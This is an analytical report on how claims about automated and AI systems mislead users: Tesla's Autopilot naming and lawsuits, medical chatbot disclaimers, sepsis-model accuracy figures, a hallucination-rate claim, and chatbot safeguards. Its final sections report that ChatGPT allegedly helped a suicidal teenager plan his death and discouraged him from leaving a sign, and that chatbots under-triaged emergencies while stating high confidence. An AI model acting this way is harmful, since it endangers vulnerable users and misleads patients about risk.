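IIHS, the insurers' research institute, came closer to isolating the effect of a product's name in a 2019 survey. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* reports that the institute asked 2,000 drivers which manoeuvres they would consider safe while using systems called Autopilot, ProPilot Assist, Driving Assistant Plus, Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist. It did not tell them the car brands or what any system did. Almost half thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot.

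Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", so these respondents were wrong. Super Cruise does allow hands-free driving, but the institute singled out Autopilot as the most misleading of the five names. Respondents were guessing from the names alone, which didn't reliably indicate what each system allowed.

The survey measured opinions about names alone, whereas an owner also has the manual, the car's alerts and some experience of driving it. Although the survey hid the brands, many people in 2019 would have connected Autopilot with Tesla anyway, so some of them may have been reporting what they had heard about Tesla's cars.

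Neither study measured crashes. The nearest evidence is a German simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness also describe. It used a more automated system that lets drivers look away from the road but may prompt them to take over. The experimenters gave some participants introductory material designed to raise their trust and others material designed to lower it. The high-trust group looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency handover and was more likely to crash.

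People may take more risks in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, and fewer with a researcher in the next seat. The two experiments showed the same pattern despite these opposite biases, so it is fairly likely that wording affects how closely people watch the road. How many real crashes the wording causes is unknown.

### Tesla's marketing and the California case

Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Both names referred to driver assistance systems. In 2017 the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, cited overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash. Board member Christopher Hart added that drivers might conclude from the name "Autopilot" that they don't need to pay attention at all.

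California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, objected to Tesla's advertising from May 2021 onwards. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) lists the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a sentence, mainly on Tesla's website, describing a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and the department said in December 2025 that they still could not.

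The department filed formal accusations against both of Tesla's licences in November 2023. Tesla later renamed the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It contested the case, arguing that the department had known about the names for years and that the accusations violated its right to free speech. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, without deciding whether the claims were true. The full hearing took place on 21–25 July 2025.

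Tesla's main defence is that it told drivers to supervise the car, and its manual did say so. Its lawyer Matthew Benedetto said at the hearing that cars with Full Self-Driving capabilities are "currently not capable of driving themselves", according to the investor site Webull. The motoring site MotorBiscuit reports that Tesla's lawyers also argued that no reasonable buyer would think otherwise.

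Judging by the participants in the AAA experiment, Tesla is probably right that most drivers know they have to supervise. But those participants also thought the car could do things it couldn't, and a driver who expects the car to brake for a construction worker will wait longer before braking herself. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the sentence on Tesla's website, since supervising requires the driver to act. Tesla could reply that "designed to be able to" described a goal, but a buyer would have to read the sentence very closely to see that Tesla was promising nothing about the car she was buying.

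The judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November 2025, finding both names misleading and ordering 30-day suspensions of both licences. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, reported this as a finding that Tesla had lied, but the judge was more careful about "Autopilot". The decision placed the word in a tradition of deliberate ambiguity that leaves a company "some level of deniability about the intended meaning", and did not find it "unambiguously false". This description is sensible because pilots do supervise an aircraft's autopilot, so the name has an accurate reading, but many drivers don't read it that way.

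The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word to market its cars in California, so neither suspension would take effect (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

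heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla asked a California court to overturn the decision, complaining that it made the company look like a fraud. According to Asianet Newsable, Tesla argues that the department never proved that consumers in the state were confused. The judge had considered surveys of people exposed to Tesla's marketing, which are relevant evidence of confusion. Tesla's objection would be stronger against a survey like the insurance institute's, where people saw only a name, without the information that comes with the car.

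Tesla's customers have had more trouble than the regulator. A group of California buyers sued over a statement on Tesla's website that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal judge allowed thousands of them to sue together, reasoning that they had probably been exposed to the statement. In October 2026 an appeals court reversed this because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen it, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case remains pending. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard. (Claims Journal also reported in October that Tesla was dropping its "Self-Driving" branding in Europe to satisfy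 regulators there.)

### The Benavides verdict

Misplaced trust was at issue in a lawsuit over a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

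In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The 33% covers everything the jury held against Tesla, so it does not show how much of the blame, if any, was due to marketing. The jury presumably assigned the rest of the blame to McGee, who had stopped watching the road.

Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage. They asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The appeal was pending at that point.

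### Do disclaimers lower trust?

Tesla put a disclaimer inside a product name when it added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". Chatbot developers more often put theirs beneath the text box or in the answer, as a note that the system can make mistakes or is not a doctor. For such a note to reduce risk, people have to notice it, understand it and act differently.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer. Others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

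Trust was high overall, averaging 3.94. The position of the disclaimer had no statistically significant effect on its reported influence, which ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with the bold disclaimer. In written answers afterwards, some participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

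This reaction makes sense. We tend to trust people who admit what they don't know, because they usually know where their knowledge ends. A standard disclaimer doesn't show users where the system's knowledge ends, since the developer attaches the same words to good answers and bad ones.

But the study is weak evidence that the effect is common. It rests on comments from an unstated number of people in a small, highly educated sample, and no participant had to act on the advice. The influence ratings are also suspect, because participants rated the influence of a disclaimer at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was none. Todkar also suggests that people overlook top banners on AI paragraphs, but the banner scored 3.11 there, and a difference of 0.01 from no disclaimer is meaningless.

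Other research is divided. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, cite one study suggesting that disclaimers alone barely change how people perceive AI-generated content. They cite another in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. They suspect that a general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" may work differently from a warning about the particular medical problem.

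### Have medical disclaimers disappeared?

Disclaimers can only work if they appear, and two studies seem to contradict each other on how often they do. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of a 2022 model's answers to medical questions and in 0.97% of answers from models released in 2025. Reis and colleagues found a disclaimer or a referral to a professional in 99% of answers from four models they ran in July 2025.

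Both studies tested xAI's Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, but Reis and colleagues found a disclaimer or referral in at least 99% of them. The tests were only a few months apart, so a change in the model probably doesn't explain the difference.

Different definitions of a disclaimer explain much of the gap. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor. Reis and colleagues counted both, on a five-step scale from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. An answer that ends "You should make an appointment with your GP" therefore doesn't count as a disclaimer in the first study but reaches the fourth step in the second.

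The two studies also used different questions. Sharma and colleagues used 500 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, including questions about drug interactions and test results. Reis and colleagues started with 1,000 messages that patients had sent to online doctors and kept the 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms, asked for advice and had not yet seen a doctor in person. Advice to see a doctor is the natural reply to nearly all of those messages.

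A third count helps separate the two explanations. In November 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten models 25 general questions about low back pain for *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026). They found disclaimers in 82.8% of the answers, counting statements such as "please consult a professional doctor".

| Study | What counted | Questions | Share of text answers |
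|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Explicit statement of the model's limits | Search-style medical questions | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Statement of limits or referral | Patients with undiagnosed symptoms | 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Disclaimer, including advice to consult a doctor | General questions about back pain | 82.8% |

The questions about back pain were more like Sharma's than Reis's, yet the result was much closer to Reis's. This suggests that the difference in definitions was the larger cause, although the models and instructions also differed. Applying both definitions to the same set of answers would settle the question. The published results from Reis and colleagues can't be used for this because they record only the highest step each answer reached, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counts as a referral.

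The decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues report is probably real on their own definition, since they applied it to every model. Its starting point is weakly supported, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their figure for medical images is harder to accept. They report that disclaimers fell to 1.05% in 2025, but they also give rates of 26% to 69% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

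"I am not a doctor" describes the source of the advice, while "see a doctor" tells the user what to do next. If a chatbot drops the first message and keeps the second, users may still see a doctor, but they may also take the chatbot's own diagnosis more seriously in the meantime. Neither message indicates how often the chatbot is wrong.

Disclaimers also don't reliably appear where errors are most likely. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models gave accurate recommendations 88.4% of the time in text but did poorly on five deliberately difficult cases with medical images. Disclaimers appeared in only 28% of the answers about those images. Five cases are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the pattern is the opposite of what patients need, which is more disclaimers where errors are more likely.

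Referrals can also become so common that they carry little information. Reis and colleagues judged that online advice would be enough at first for about a third of their patients, but three of the four models told most of these patients to see a professional. Urgent referrals were more informative, because only 4% to 10% of them, depending on the model, went to patients with low-urgency problems. A user who is told to seek help immediately therefore has good reason to treat that differently from the usual advice to see a professional.

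## Accuracy figures for medical AI and what outside tests found

Companies that sell AI to hospitals usually publish an accuracy figure, whereas disclaimers on medical chatbots give no error rate. The companies are often reporting a real test honestly, but the figure can still lead a hospital to expect too much. The test used the developer's patients, definition of the disease and alarm setting, all of which may differ from the hospital's.

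The best-documented case is software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and kills many hospital patients. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic medical records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes from data in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the first version against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published totals give this breakdown:

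| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model catches. Here it caught 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The false alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert. That was 6,128 out of 35,903, or 17%. Papers often give the complement, 83%, and call it specificity. Staff on the ward mostly notice the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right. It was 12%, so they would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

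"Accuracy" in the everyday sense, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 80%. An alarm that never went off would score higher, at about 93%, because 93% of the stays didn't involve sepsis. This kind of accuracy is close to useless for a rare condition.

Developers more often quote the area under the curve, or AUC. For a sepsis model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63.

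An AUC doesn't measure the share of sepsis patients a tool catches, which depends on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a news release about a later study, explains an AUC of 0.87 by saying that the AI "could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". Most readers would misread this as meaning that it catches 87 of every 100 sepsis patients.

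### The definition of the outcome

Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a small sample doesn't explain the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, attributed it to how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted cases hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between departments and hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions.

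A warning helps only if it arrives before the staff have worked out the problem for themselves. The 2024 study tested how timing affected the model's accuracy, using data from 77,000 adults at the same medical centre. The AUC was 0.87 with every prediction from the hospital stay included. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they kept only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's input data reflect the clinicians' own suspicions, since doctors order cultures and antibiotics for patients they are already worried about. A hospital that bought the model for early warnings because of the 0.87 figure would mostly get alerts that confirmed what its doctors already thought.

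A badly chosen outcome can also hide harm to one group of patients. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected patients for extra care by using their past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly. Its developers missed the problem even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias.

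Even among respectable definitions of sepsis, a model's measured accuracy depends on which one is used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the one used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of patients who counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.94. The research definition gave a lower AUC than the quality-reporting one but the highest share of correct alerts of the three, so the definition that makes the model look best also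 depends on the measure used.

### Epic's reply and the choice of threshold

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants alerts on more patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It added that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that even in the researchers' set-up the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

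The point about the threshold answers only half of the criticism, because raising it would reduce false alarms but make the model miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. A threshold of 6 was also within the range Epic recommended. Changing the threshold wouldn't change the AUC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on it. Tuning couldn't have changed the AUC much either, because the first version used fixed weights, so a hospital could presumably adjust little beyond the threshold and who received the alerts.

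The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so a prompt response to the alert might have helped them. They made up 7% of all the sepsis cases. To reach them, staff would have had to deal with 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each of these patients. Some hospitals might accept that workload, but they couldn't have estimated it from an AUC.

Epic later made the opposite complaint about another study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the study's researchers used a threshold several points higher than most customers do, which delayed the alerts. Both complaints may be fair, since a threshold can be too low for one use and too high for another. If so, a performance figure means little to a hospital unless it was measured at the threshold the hospital will use.

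A hospital can't safely borrow another hospital's threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model at four US health systems and found the threshold score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

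### Different patients

Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, the model produces 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so nearly one alert in three is right. In a hospital where 2% develop it, the model produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one in nine is right. Nurses at the second hospital will learn to ignore the alerts much faster, even though the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate are the same in both places.

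A model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, also depends on the mix of patients. It rises when the test includes many people who are obviously not at risk. For example, a model might rank a patient with sepsis above another seriously ill patient 70% of the time, and above a patient with a sprained ankle 99% of the time. Its AUC would be about 0.85 if half the patients without sepsis had sprained ankles and the rest were seriously ill, but about 0.93 if four-fifths had sprained ankles.

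At Mass General Brigham, about 68% of encounters were patients treated in the emergency department and sent home. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases. For predictions about the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues explain that almost everyone in intensive care already has abnormal readings, so those readings give the model less information. A hospital that relied on the overall AUC to buy the software mainly for its intensive care unit would be using a figure calculated mostly from other patients.

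The original model had the same weakness. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the original model's AUC across all outside tests as ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

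### Pieces and one error in 100,000

A sepsis model's predictions can be checked against later diagnoses, but for software that writes text, someone has to decide what counts as an error and then look for it.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. He alleged that it had made deceptive claims about its products' accuracy, and that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time.

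The rule of three requires about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe hallucinations to support the advertised rate. If reviewers find one, the requirement rises to about 474,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* puts the company's output at more than 5.4 million summaries, but only those that someone has compared with the patient's record count as evidence. If a clinician needed five minutes for each, reviewing 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the requirement doubles from 300,000 to 600,000.

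Readers can also easily overlook the word "severe." The rate excludes every error below the top of the company's severity scale, and there may be many of those. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* omits the qualifier and describes the claim as an error rate of less than 1 per 100,000. Since a specialist publication described the claim this way, a busy hospital manager might also read it as covering all errors.

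Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented an agreement which doesn't mention the safety of its products. It also said the industry has no common scale for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is true, but somewhat damaging to the company, because customers can't know what the advertised rate means without knowing the company's private scale.

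The settlement imposed no fine and did not establish the true rate. For five years, unless the Attorney General agrees to end the terms sooner, Pieces must clearly disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it advertises. It must also give customers documentation of the kinds of data and models behind its products, their intended uses, their known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely. These terms are sensible because a hospital that knows the definition and method could do the calculation for the 300,000 summaries itself.

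### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

A hospital can test software on its own patients before relying on it, but a person asking a chatbot about chest pain can't test it first. Outside tests are therefore the main check on consumer products, and their results need the same scrutiny as developers' own results.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested its triage, or advice on how soon a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department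 immediately.

The result that drew attention was that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 replies about two conditions. The supplementary data also include four classic emergencies, which the 52% leaves out:

| Emergency | Replies that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
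| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta, combined | 0 of 128 |

The share across all six conditions is 17%. Neither number estimates how often ChatGPT Health misjudges real emergencies, because the researchers chose the cases, and 16 versions of one story are closer to one test than to 16 independent ones. The asthma result is still alarming. The patient's test results pointed to impending respiratory failure, but the chatbot repeatedly said that a doctor's visit within a day or two would be enough, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

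Adding laboratory results sometimes made the chatbot's advice worse. It handled all 16 ketoacidosis cases correctly when it had only the symptoms, but got 5 of 16 wrong when it also had laboratory results, some of which it called reassuring. In one case of suicidal thoughts with an identified method, a crisis message appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them.

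Someone defending the product could cite another figure from the same study: 81% of all 960 replies in the main test fell within the range the doctors considered acceptable. That total includes 384 replies about cases where the doctors accepted either of the two most urgent answers, and the chatbot was almost never wrong on those. It also includes mild cases that needed only home care, where the chatbot sent people to a doctor unnecessarily 65% of the time. Both "81% acceptable" and "missed half of emergencies" would mislead a patient.

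The answer format may explain part of the failure. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original wording, which requires a single letter and discourages questions, 17% of replies to the emergency cases were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the share rose to 50%. In every free-text "failure", the model recommended getting care the same day. The scale has no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the scoring counted same-day care as "within 24 to 48 hours".

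In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. Three models mostly or always failed an asthma case when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer in their own words. Results that vary this much make it hard to estimate a firm failure rate. But none of this clears ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test, and with the original wording all of the other models' emergency failures also came from an asthma case.

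The test discouraged chatbots from asking questions, which they can do in real use but often don't. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations in which the patient reveals information in stages. When the model should have asked for more information before recommending anything, only 33.5% of replies did so, even after an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped to write these cases and also classified the replies, with checks by human reviewers, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

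Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to warn them of errors either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the models, when asked, rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

### A claim that held up

Outside tests have matched Epic's figures for its revised sepsis model much more closely than its figures for the original. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients' records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 encounters at their four health systems. Epic also reported that 14% to 20% of alerts would be correct at the setting that catches 60% of cases. The outside figures were 13% to 26% at the four systems and 20% at Mass General Brigham.

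Epic's statement that at least four in five alerts will be false is more useful to a hospital than an AUC of 0.86, because the hospital can use it to plan for the workload. The AUC alone would have encouraged the hospital to expect far fewer false alerts.

The revised model also seems to warn of sepsis before clinicians suspect it. At the four health systems, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that the AUC barely dropped when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. However, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, another sign that a doctor is worried, so the model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion.

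These figures exclude some sepsis patients, which a hospital could easily overlook. Epic advises against using the scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model catches about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Epic disclosed the limitation, but a hospital that told its staff the 60% figure without mentioning the exclusion would be overclaiming.

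The figures also do not show that the model saves lives, and neither of the 2026 studies was designed to measure deaths. One earlier before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model, but the study identified patients through billing codes, and closer attention to sepsis may have added milder cases to the count. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised model, and more than 100 were still using the original.

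## Assurances about chatbot safeguards and the lawsuits that followed

A hospital can at least ask what share of sepsis cases a model catches, but parents who ask whether a chatbot is safe for a suicidal teenager usually hear that it has safeguards. A company can truthfully say this once it has built any safeguard, without telling parents how often its safeguards fail.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of protection in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct people to a crisis line. Separate programs called classifiers block replies that break the rules. ChatGPT suggests a break in very long sessions. Human reviewers look at conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others and may contact the police. For privacy reasons, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases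 to the police at the time.

### Why the assurance is hard to word

Whether these layers work depends partly on the user's wording. A user who writes that she wants to die is easier to recognise than one who asks for help with a story about a character who wants to die. Small changes can matter too. ChatGPT Health stopped showing a crisis message once a test case included laboratory results.

The risk of a bad reply also grows with the length of the conversation. If a chatbot replies well 99.9% of the time and no reply affects the next, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 2% over 20 replies and about 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). A heavy user therefore runs a much higher risk than an occasional one even if the safeguards never weaken. In practice they can weaken, because a model writes each reply from the conversation so far, and hundreds of messages about despair probably make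 it behave differently from how it did at the start.

Updates change a chatbot without changing its name. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so a parent who tried the chatbot in July tested a different model from the one her child used in September.

*OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in a million of them had a dangerous conversation each week, that would be more than 800 people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3 million conversations, none of them dangerous, to show that the rate per conversation was no higher than one in a million.

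### The Raine case and the August 2025 admission

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats, that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and wrote a suicide note for him. They also allege that when he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to.

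*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that, according to the suit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot also mentions suicide when it urges someone to call a suicide hotline. The quoted messages are much stronger evidence. In its answer to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be true. If ChatGPT made those referrals and the quoted messages are accurate, the safeguard existed but failed.

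A few weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" in some instances, which it called rare. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, giving an answer that breaks its own rules. It also acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

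This disclosure was useful because OpenAI named a condition under which the product gets worse. But the company gave no failure rate and didn't say how long a conversation had to be before the risk rose. The people who most needed the warning were talking to ChatGPT for hours at a time, and few of them were likely to read a company blog.

OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness but gave no dates. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI knew for months and left the problem out when describing its safeguards, or discovered it only that summer, in which case its earlier statements may have matched the evidence it had.

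The next month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan and promised parental controls within a month. The company released them on schedule in September. Florida objects that the controls work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's, and that even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations".

### The October 2025 figures

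OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of distress and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the replies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated cut in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
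| Automated test score, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Cut in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The suicide figure covers conversations with explicit signs of planning or intent. It does not mean that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people are already distressed when they start talking to it. The estimate still gave outsiders a first idea of how many users could be at risk.

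It also depends on how well OpenAI's software detects distress. OpenAI explained that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. Some of the 1.2 million may therefore not be at risk, and the count misses others who are. If the software tends to miss veiled or unusual messages, the estimated improvement in real use may leave out some of the conversations that ChatGPT handles worst.

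The 91% figure is the most likely to mislead, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the 9% of failures by 1.2 million people and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal users a week, or to claim from the 91% that nine in ten suicidal users get a good answer. Sampling error isn't the problem, since a test of more than 1,000 conversations has a margin of only about two percentage points.

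The 65% reduction concerns real use, but OpenAI's announcement gives no starting rate, so readers can't tell how many bad replies remain. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people received one reply that mattered each week. If 10% of those replies were bad before the update, 42,000 a week would still be bad afterwards. If 1% were bad before, 4,200 a week would still be bad.

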